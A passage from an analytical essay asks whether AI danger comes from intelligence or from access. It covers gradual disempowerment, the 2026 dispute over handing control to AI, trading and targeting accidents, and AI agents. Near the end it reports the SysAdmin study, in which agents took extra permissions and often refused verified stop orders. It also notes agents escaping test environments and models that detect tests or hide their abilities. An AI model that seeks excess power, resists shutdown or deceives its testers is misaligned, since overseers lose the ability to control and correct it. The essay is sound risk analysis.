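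The expected-loss formula avoids this problem because it multiplies a rate, a probability and an average loss, rather than scores for different properties. It leaves open where those numbers come from. It also counts only deaths, so it can't show who would decide what happened next.

### Whose intelligence, and whose agency?

The crude trigger is dangerous only because physicists and engineers used a great deal of intelligence to build the weapons it controls. Someone who links danger to intelligence could therefore argue that the danger still came from intelligence, that of the people who built the weapons.

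A machine with access to weapons doesn't need intelligence of its own to be dangerous, because people can put their intelligence into tools that others use without understanding them. Someone who can't explain combustion can still burn down a library. Humans also designed the weapons, so superhuman intelligence wasn't necessary at any stage.

But a simple system can only use effectors that already exist, so its danger depends on what people have built and connected to it. In a world without nuclear weapons, the trigger would be a harmless box that counted explosions, while a superintelligence might invent something just as destructive as those weapons. Within this limit, intelligence and existing technology can substitute for each other.

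People can also supply the agency that an AI lacks. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals of its own. People chose the target, gathered information about it and planned the attack. A government could similarly use an AI that was superb at hacking or persuasion but never set itself a goal. Government officials would decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to resistance. A catastrophe of this kind might come sooner than one caused by an independent AI, because it wouldn't require AI that could make long-term plans.

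Turchin and Denkenberger think narrow AI might give its owners a decisive strategic advantage. For example, the secret service of a nuclear superpower could use narrow AI to play geopolitics like a board game, or to make better use of the data and money the service already had. They expect this advantage to be much weaker than a superintelligence's, and think using the advantage might require a real war.

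If the owners won, though, people would control human fate, using AI as a weapon, so AI wouldn't have crossed the threshold of influence. The crude trigger could just about cross it, because even though someone chose to switch it on, nobody would have chosen a war it started over a false alarm.

### Can a simple system do permanent harm?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that AI can pose a serious risk without being superintelligent. A system with fairly limited abilities can have a large effect if it is widely used or has a critical job. One action could start a chain of failures that continues even after the system stops running. But they don't think this shows that current or moderately capable AI could cause a permanent catastrophe. To show that, someone would have to explain how the damage would spread, why the safeguards would fail, and why the survivors could never recover.

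They count three outcomes as permanent catastrophes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. If p is the chance of a global catastrophe and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three, the chance of reaching a permanent outcome through such a catastrophe is

p × (1 − Q).

The chance of recovery can change which system is more dangerous. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the crude trigger has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and people would recover in 99% of cases. Its yearly chance of causing permanent harm is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. If a superintelligence is a tenth as likely to cause a catastrophe, but people would recover in only 10% of cases, its yearly chance of causing permanent harm is 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009. The superintelligence is then nine times as likely to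 cause permanent harm, even though the trigger is ten times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

There is good reason to expect this difference, because the trigger can't do anything else after it has fired. Survivors would face radiation, hunger and ruined cities, but not an opponent. A superintelligence could look for survivors and counter each attempt to rebuild. In terms of Ashby's law, the trigger has only one response, so it can't counter the new ones people keep trying.

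This reason has exceptions. Sotala points out that even a temporary catastrophe could make a later one more likely, because weakened institutions would find it harder to cooperate and plan. The world would then be less able to deal with another AI project that got out of control. Kahn's doomsday machine wouldn't need to adapt, because by assumption it leaves no survivors. A simple system that controlled such a machine could be as dangerous to human survival as a superintelligence.

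It is much less certain that any existing effector is that destructive. Maas and colleagues describe continuing debates about when and why a nuclear war would meet even their definition of a global catastrophe, which is far short of extinction. A billion deaths would be the worst event in history, but more than seven billion people would still be alive, and humanity might still be able to choose its future.

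A crude trigger is as dangerous as a superintelligence when a single action through existing equipment does all the harm and nobody has time to stop it. It is less dangerous than a superintelligence if it has to gain new access, defeat people who keep changing their methods, or prevent them from recovering. The difference is clearest in ruling people. The trigger could endanger them, but it couldn't make a demand, judge whether they had met it, or change it when circumstances changed. Its owners could also disconnect it before it fired, and it couldn't resist. It could keep power only if people chose to leave it connected, or had come to depend on it so much that they no longer felt able to switch it off.

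## Could people hand over control without any takeover?

People might leave an AI system connected because it is useful, and keep giving it more to do for the same reason. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence this way, without any AI seizing power or even trying to. They say this wouldn't require a sudden jump in AI's abilities either. Companies, governments and ordinary people would each hand over a little control at a time because doing so benefited them.

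### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues see two reasons why economies and governments give people roughly what they want, at least some of the time. People steer institutions explicitly, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. They also steer institutions implicitly, because institutions can't run without human work and thought. A customer can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and the customer has money mainly because they can do useful work too.

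The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one role after another.
2. Competition rewards delegation. A company that checks every AI decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals.
3. The economy, culture and the state come to depend less on people, who therefore have less influence over them.
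4. Where these institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI pursues the rewards more effectively.
5. Losses in one institution spread to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against limits on AI.
6. In the end people can't command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

Expectations can speed this up. If students think AI will soon do a job, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need AI more. The warning signs might also be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so workers could be doing well shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

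The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. If AI can create and spread ideas by itself, that limit weakens. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm and spread partly because people found it entertaining, so it is only weak evidence that culture could become harmful to people.

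### A state that doesn't need its citizens

The argument is easiest to follow for a state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a share s of a government's revenue depends on people's work, and the rest comes from taxes on AI companies. Citizens demand political rights that would cost the rulers the equivalent of 10% of revenue. If the rulers refuse, half the workforce will strike, which would cost s/2. The rulers do better by giving in only if

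s/2 > 10%, or s > 20%.

When s is 80%, a strike would cost 40% of revenue, so the rulers give in. If s then falls by ten percentage points a year, after six years they no longer have a financial reason to give in. A year later, a strike would cost them only 5% of revenue. People still do some useful work then, and government payments might have made them richer than before, but threatening to strike no longer gets them anything.

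The rulers might still fear their own army. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, soldiers and police can refuse orders, and a government can't do too much harm to the population its soldiers and police come from. Automated weapons and surveillance would weaken both restraints, and might let the government stop protests before they grew. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

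The closest real examples are rentier states, which live mostly on oil or other outside income. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments depend less on their citizens when they don't have to tax them. But Norway grew rich on oil and stayed democratic, so citizens don't always lose rights when their government depends on them less. Rentier states are also run by humans, so they only show citizens losing influence to their rulers. AI would control human fate only if the rulers lost control as well.

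### How rulers could lose control too

Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) describes power shifting to AI systems that were "initially simple and of limited intelligence" as people upgrade them and give them more responsibility. This could affect people at the top of an organization. In his example, nobody at a company dares to ignore its AI adviser, because a manager who follows bad advice can blame the system.

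Suppose a manager thinks there is a probability q that the advice is wrong. Following wrong advice would cost the manager b in blame, and rejecting right advice would cost B. A manager who cares only about avoiding blame will overrule the adviser only if

q × b > (1 − q) × B, or q > B/(B + b).

If B is nine times b, the manager has to be more than 90% sure that the advice is wrong before ignoring it. A manager who is 80% sure will follow it anyway. For this to happen, the adviser only has to be good enough that the company punishes people for ignoring it. If the company punished both mistakes equally, the threshold would fall to 50%.

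The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave another version of the idea in "What failure looks like" (2019). In the passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, machine learning makes people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a slow catastrophe. For example, a school system might use AI to raise test scores every year while pupils understood less and less, and its officials would see only success. Christiano also thought training could produce patterns that try to expand their own influence, so his version includes some power-seeking.

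In 2023, Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a "production web" of automated companies in which nobody has to be in charge. The companies prefer to trade with one another because it is faster. Once they can supply everything they need, they have no commercial reason to protect people, and there is no ruler for people to overthrow or bargain with. In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that risk in the 2030s. That is one researcher's judgement, and it depends on people failing to intervene at any point while the web is forming.

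### How much intelligence does each stage take?

An AI can take over a person's work without being smarter than they are, because price, speed and convenience can matter as much as skill. Suppose a translator charges $200 for ten good pages. An AI produces ten worse pages for $5, and an editor charges $30 to correct them. The customer saves $165 by choosing the AI, even though the translator is better at translating and at almost everything else.

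But the argument as a whole needs much more than this, because AI systems would have to match people across nearly all the work that institutions need. No single system would have to do all of it or surpass the best humans. AI may improve in small steps, but Kulveit and colleagues still expect it to end up competing with people in almost every role, including decision-making and companionship. Sotala notes that once narrow AI has taken over the tasks it can do, the remaining ones require an adaptability that it lacks.

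| Stage | What AI needs | Must it be smarter than people? |
|---|---|---|
| People delegate a task | Acceptable results that are cheaper or faster | No |
| Institutions stop needing most workers | Many systems that together can do nearly all work | No, but a few narrow systems wouldn't be enough |
| The state stops needing consent | Reliable administration, surveillance and policing | No |
| People can't take decisions back | Machines that keep running without human help, or people who can't organise | Only if it has to defeat people who unite against it |

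*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly lists the AI's competence in a gradual loss of control as "variable". It classes the risk as unintentional and caused by many agents.

The last stage, when people can no longer take back control, is the hardest to judge. People might have forgotten how to do the work, or each country might be afraid to give up AI before its rivals did. An automated police force might also stop anyone who tried to regain control. None of these obstacles requires AI smarter than humans. However, as long as power stations and chip factories need human staff, people can still regain control by refusing to work. To make the loss permanent, AI would need robots that could maintain the machines it runs on, so its physical abilities may matter more at this stage than its intelligence.

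If only a failure to organise keeps people from taking back control, an accident might still unite them, and AI of ordinary ability could then lose the conflict. Superior intelligence would make people's loss of control much harder to reverse, but it doesn't seem necessary for that loss to happen.

### Would capable AI warn people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that people could avoid this outcome if they solved alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend. The leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would then have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them that they were about to lose control and help them reach an agreement to prevent it. Cooperation might not be very hard, since there would be only a few dozen of these leaders and they would deal with one another repeatedly.

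This is a good objection to a gradual loss of control to loyal superintelligence, but it is weaker if the AI is less intelligent. An assistant no better than a good human analyst might not foresee the combined effect of thousands of decisions to delegate. A gradual handover to loyal AI may therefore be more likely when the AI is moderately capable than when it is superintelligent.

Even an excellent warning helps only if people want to hear it. The notes also describe an opposing case, meant to be as convincing as possible, in which around 20 leading AI companies compete and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for customers. Many customers choose AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, then treat warnings from users of more truthful AI as attacks on their status. It also matters whom the AI is loyal to, because a system that faithfully serves a company's profits might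 help bring about a society that none of the company's directors wants.

### Could owners and voters take power back?

Another objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people who lose their wages won't necessarily lose their wealth. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to their human owners. If the systems do earn wages, competition among huge numbers of copies may keep their pay very low, and governments could tax it at more than 50%. The result might be extreme inequality, with a few people controlling almost everything. The notes include a guess that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

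That estimate is only a guess, but the objection exposes a gap in the argument, because a world ruled by a few rich people is still ruled by people. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning land didn't give the aristocrats control over the new sources of wealth. But the entrepreneurs were also people who owned property. To replace today's owners in the same way, AI would have to own property or make decisions for owners who no longer checked or overruled it.

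Voters could try to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI may own and taxing the revenue it generates, but expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by getting around it. Solving one problem can also make another worse. If the state gave everyone an income from AI profits, people could still buy food, but they would rely for that income on a state that no longer needed them.

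The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes a problem worse but leave out the feedback that could stop it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over new technology. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break could come before the AI itself. Similarly, in a bank run, customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

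Jedlička expects AI's course to branch, reverse or change abruptly, which makes a smooth, quiet handover look less likely but doesn't rule one out. In the example of the state, people who saw what was coming could strike while s was still 80% and win permanent rights. Resistance could also backfire if riots led the government to automate its police sooner.

People have also long delegated decisions. No one person sets the price of bread in a market economy, and large bureaucracies regularly produce results that none of their officials wanted, yet humanity has survived both. Kulveit and colleagues reply that markets and bureaucracies have always been made up of people. Officials could bend a rule, soldiers could refuse to fire, and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. This is a good reason not to rely too much on past experience. But nobody has seen an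 economy or a state that can do without people, so there is also no direct evidence that one would stop serving them.

### The November 2026 dispute

In October 2026, Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture about what he called the "silent consensus" in the AI industry. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry largely accepted a future in which AI increasingly controls companies and governments. They accepted it because they thought it was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. Ball urged his audience to reject this view. He later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* and stated that it expressed his own views, not necessarily OpenAI's.

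In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Mills based this on accounts from people familiar with internal discussions and on past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

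Supporters of handing over such decisions compare them to driving. They argue that if self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the idea of a gradual handover "terrible", according to Castro (2026) in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

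Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He argued that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes for the same reason that people might reject an autocracy even if it made decisions more efficiently. In the follow-up article *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills reports that Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its original report.

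Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that readers could reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements, but argued that most AI companies reject a handover without having a better plan.

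Amodei's distinction seems right for a single task. A passenger in a self-driving car chooses the destination, can tell whether the car has reached it, and can take a different car next time. The distinction is less clear when people can't check the result or give the job to someone else. Amodei recognises part of this problem, since he thinks people may need to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful AI without adequate human supervision.

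People could also hand over government by giving AI many separate tasks. A ministry might be able to replace any one of its AI systems but not all of them at once, and in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario nobody ever has to vote for AI to govern. Counting the tasks AI does wouldn't show how close this was. For example, Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), but this figure doesn't measure who decided what to build. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more relevant measures, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

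Some people think a deliberate handover could be good. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that it is unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent, at what point most of humanity would have consented, or what democracy would then mean. Evidence that the AI made good decisions would help establish its benevolence, but not people's consent. Letting AI make decisions would also be safer if people kept the power to reverse them.

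People have more reason to hand over control deliberately as AI's judgement improves relative to their own, so if they ever choose to, it will probably be to AI they consider smarter than themselves. A gradual handover could begin much earlier, with systems that are cheaper than people but not smarter.

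## What do automation accidents and present-day AI agents show?

Companies and armies already give automated systems extensive access, and some of these systems have failed badly. If influence matters more than intelligence, the harm they did should depend more on what they had access to and how fast they acted than on how intelligent they were. Three cases roughly test this prediction: two failures in American share trading, and the use of AI to choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran. None of them came close to determining humanity's fate, so they are evidence about how much harm a system can do and how people lose control, but not about whether an AI could gain control and keep it.

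### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to one very large sale, according to an edited summary of their report in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

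High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, bought many of these contracts and were soon trading them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived.

A simplified model shows how this can get out of hand. Let S be the number of contracts the program sells in a minute and B the ordinary trading by everyone else. Suppose each contract the program sells leads other traders to make m extra trades. In the next minute the program sells

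0.09 × (B + (1 + m)S).

If m is 0, the program's sales settle at about 10% of B. If m is 5, they settle at about 20%. If m is more than about 10, the program sells more every minute until it has nothing left to sell or nobody is buying. The real value of m is unknown, but in this model one multiplication per minute is enough to produce a runaway sale.

At 2:45:28, about 13 minutes after the sale began, an automatic safety mechanism at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise. Nobody stopped the program, which kept selling until about 2:51. Most shares were back to normal prices by around 3 p.m., and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below earlier prices. Some of those shares had sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

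The same company had made another sale of at least this size within the previous year. That time it used both human traders and programs that took account of price, time and volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May 2010 the same number took 20 minutes. The comparison supports the prediction about speed, since the seller and the market were the same. But in May traders were already nervous because of the Greek debt crisis, and the program was cruder than the earlier ones. A slightly more sophisticated program would probably have done less damage.

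The sale may not have been the only cause. The market regulator, the CFTC, announced in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) that a British trader had admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. Sarao had used spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded as prices fell. Together with other short-term traders, they never held more than 6,000 contracts overall, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The crash seems to have come from several systems each behaving roughly as usual, with some contribution from Sarao's spoofing.

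### Knight Capital

The second failure involved even less intelligence. Knight Capital was a large American broker, and its router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this router went wrong on August 1, 2012:

1. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions in 2003 but left the code on its servers.
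2. In 2005, Knight moved the part of the code that counted completed purchases and sales. The old function could no longer detect when it had filled an order, and nobody tested it again.
3. In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
4. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When customers' orders arrived with this setting, the eighth server ran the old function and kept sending orders without end.

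In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with unintended stock positions worth billions of dollars and lost more than $460 million. It merged with another firm the following year.

The router's speed made the mistake expensive, but Knight's staff had an hour and a half to prevent it. In that time before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails about the error, but staff didn't generally read such messages. After the opening, senior employees could see a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers run the old function too.

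Knight did not meet Wiener's condition for stopping a machine in time, mostly because it was slow to notice the problem and decide what to do. Disconnecting the router would have limited the loss, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

All eight servers had the same access to the market, and seven of them handled the orders correctly until the attempted repair. Faulty code therefore caused the mistake, while access and speed determined how much it cost. A very intelligent system might have noticed that it was buying the same shares thousands of times over. A simple counter could also have detected this, and the old function had one until Knight moved it.

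### Maven and the Minab school strike

Palantir's Maven Smart System is far more capable than a trading program. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to a Pentagon official, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. The official said it also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and suggested how to attack and with which weapons. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude.

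The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on February 28, 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Spending half an hour checking each of the first thousand targets that day would have taken 500 hours, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. Planners can check some targets in advance, but a faster system needs more reviewers to keep the same standard of care.

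On the first morning of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 deaths, including scores of children, while a United Nations mission later counted 157. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to US responsibility, though the US military had not officially accepted it.

There are several accounts of what part AI played:

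- **Human error.** Officials told The New York Times that the strike probably reflected a common kind of wartime mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, although newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance.
- **Information that never arrived.** US records listed the building as a naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note because the military's computer systems didn't share information.
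- **Reliance on AI as one of several causes.** According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review found that old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven all contributed. This is a weaker finding than the headline suggests.
- **A recommendation from Maven.** EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said he believed that a person made the final decision.

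Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Egypt Independent reports lawmakers as saying that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that US Central Command, which ran the operation, has withheld it since. Until the military publishes it, outsiders can't tell how much difference Maven made.

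These accounts are mostly compatible. Maven could have recommended the school because its data were old, and a person could have approved the strike because there was too little time or staff to check. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and that people may have been unable to keep up. If the officials are right, Minab fits the prediction quite well, since the harm came from weapons, speed and bad data. Minab would be weak evidence about AI if the cause was purely human error, because armies were bombing the wrong buildings long before they used AI.

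A more intelligent system might have helped here too. It could have warned the reviewers if it had found the 2019 note or compared old and new satellite images. Central Command seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it afterwards tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

### How much can three accidents prove?

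| | Flash Crash program | Knight's router | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could do | Sell at a fixed share of trading volume | Split orders and send them to exchanges | Combine intelligence, recommend targets and plan strikes |
| What it could reach | The E-Mini market, and through it US share prices | US stock exchanges | Military data, and weapons through the people who approved strikes |
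| How long it took to stop | An automatic pause ended the fall after 13 minutes, but nobody stopped the program | About 45 minutes | Nobody stopped the strike in time |
| What people recovered | Most prices within half an hour, and money from cancelled trades | Control of the router, but not the $460 million | Nothing for the victims. The military changed its procedures |

Harm doesn't increase steadily with intelligence. Knight's old function was very simple, yet it nearly ruined a large company. But Maven was both the most capable of the three systems and the only one connected to weapons, so we can't separate the effect of its ability from the effect of its access by comparing the three. Comparing the two large sales with each other, and Knight's eight servers with one another, gives better evidence because fewer things differed.

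Such cases are also a biased sample, because people write reports about systems that fail, not about the thousands with similar access that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies run 10,000 simple systems and 10 very clever ones, and that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious accident in a year. On average, the simple systems would have ten accidents a year and the clever ones would have one in a century. Anyone who read only the accident reports would think simple systems were much more dangerous, although each system was equally likely to fail. In 2010 and 2012, there were no highly intelligent systems to compare with.

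In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) adapt a method from safety engineering to identify, before an accident happens, how control could be lost. The method uses a control loop like the one Chin and colleagues describe. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give it when needed, gives it when it isn't needed, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

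Knight's staff made at least two of these mistakes by disconnecting the router too late and giving the healthy servers a harmful command. At Minab, the controller's information was at least partly at fault, since the note about the site never reached the people who needed it. The Flash Crash fits less well because nobody controlled the whole market, and Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller for later work.

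Barrett and colleagues name several routes to loss of control that don't require a clever AI. A controller may be too slow for the system it controls, may depend on it too much to switch it off, or may overestimate a weak AI and give it a job it can't do. But they also list AI that hides its abilities during testing or deceives its operators, which takes much more intelligence. Their method doesn't estimate how common each route is. Their only worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to look for bomb threats in chat messages, so their work adds possible causes rather than new evidence about real accidents.

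None of the three systems resisted being stopped. Even so, Knight's staff took 45 minutes to stop theirs, which suggests that people are bad at controlling even a very simple program. But they did stop it, and the argument that control requires superior intelligence is about systems that people are actively fighting. Any evidence about those systems has to come from AI agents.

### What today's agents can and can't do

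Today's AI has extremely uneven abilities. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

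Earlier that month, Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent's work on freelance projects that clients had paid for is at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent had scored 2.5%. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2's work was worse than a professional's on more than half of the projects.

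Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "jagged". It shows that ability alone is a poor guide to danger. An AI helped settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics without physically harming anyone, because it only had to produce a proof. Knight's router was dangerous because it could spend its owner's money, even though it couldn't count its own trades.

### What agents do with an administrator's access

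In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) tested whether AI agents take more power than they need. They put seven models in charge of a simulated computer system and gave them routine jobs, such as configuring a service or creating a user account. The models could do each job without extra power, but extra power could be useful. For example, a model that had to create an account with limited permissions might also give itself full administrator rights. The researchers counted this as power-seeking, along with hoarding resources, resisting shutdown, changing the system without authorisation and hiding what it had done.

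They tested each model under four conditions: with a warning of termination if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, with a notice that people would review its work for shortcuts, with both messages, and with neither. Every model did ten jobs in a row, ten times in each condition, so the total number of jobs was

7 models × 4 conditions × 10 runs × 10 jobs = 2,800.

An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed in 40, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 5.56%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate and accounted for more than half of the 40 cases, but part of this was confusion rather than a bid for power. The model could see the names of later jobs and sometimes started on them without waiting for instructions, guessing what they involved.

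The threat of termination didn't increase the overall rate of power-seeking. Before correction, the rate was 1% with the threat alone and 2% with neither message, a difference of about seven jobs, which is too few to conclude much. Job difficulty seemed to matter more. The rate was 8.7% for jobs that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1% for those that took five or fewer.

All seven models had the same access, so access can't explain why some misused it more often than others. Greater competence doesn't obviously explain it either. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most jobs, at least 75% in every condition, and its rate of misuse was only about 1%. Grok 4 Fast completed at most 43% and had no cases of misuse, partly because it gave up early on difficult jobs and so had fewer chances to cheat or take extra permissions. A system may need some skill and persistence before it misuses its access,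 which would be a reason to think intelligence matters.

The most worrying result was that the models often refused orders to stop. During some jobs, the experimenters sent a security alert with the correct verification code, telling the model to abandon its work. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a different kind of proof. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60–70% of the alerts, describing them in its written reasoning as attempts at manipulation because they arrived as ordinary user messages. Azarm and colleagues scored these refusals separately from power-seeking.

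A bank clerk is right to refuse an order from a stranger on the phone, and an agent that obeyed anyone with a stolen code would be unsafe. But the refusals show that owners of an agent with wide access need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its agreement. The experimenters could still shut down the simulated computer, so the refusals didn't put the models beyond human control.

The low rate of power-seeking is only partly reassuring. When Azarm and colleagues explicitly told a model to seek power, the judge flagged it in all 40 runs, so the test can detect obvious cases, but it may miss subtle ones. The human reviewers checked only a sample of the jobs the judge cleared, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A session of ten short jobs also gives an agent little time to benefit from extra power, and developers have released more capable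 models since the study. Even a low rate could matter at scale. If the rate stayed at 1.4%, a million such jobs a day would produce about 14,000 cases daily.

### Agents in the outside world

Criminals have also given AI agents access to real targets. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the ones the centre had seen.

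This is close to what the prediction implies. The attackers did more harm because AI let them try known methods more often, not because it gave them new ones. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of at least one success. With 5,000 attempts the chance is more than 99%, even though the attempts are no more sophisticated. However, people chose the targets and ran the attacks, so these are cases of AI used as a tool rather than AI out of control.

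In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached outside systems. The agents obtained access that nobody had intended to give them, as Bostrom would expect of an intelligent system, though their abilities were well short of superintelligence. This counts against the simplest version of the rival view, in which machines have only the access that people give them.

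People contained these incidents, as they did the trading failures. Brian Jackson noted that OpenAI could still shut down the models that broke into Hugging Face. The agents gained temporary access, but they didn't show that they could keep it if the owners tried to take it back.

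## Should safety tests and laws watch intelligence or access?

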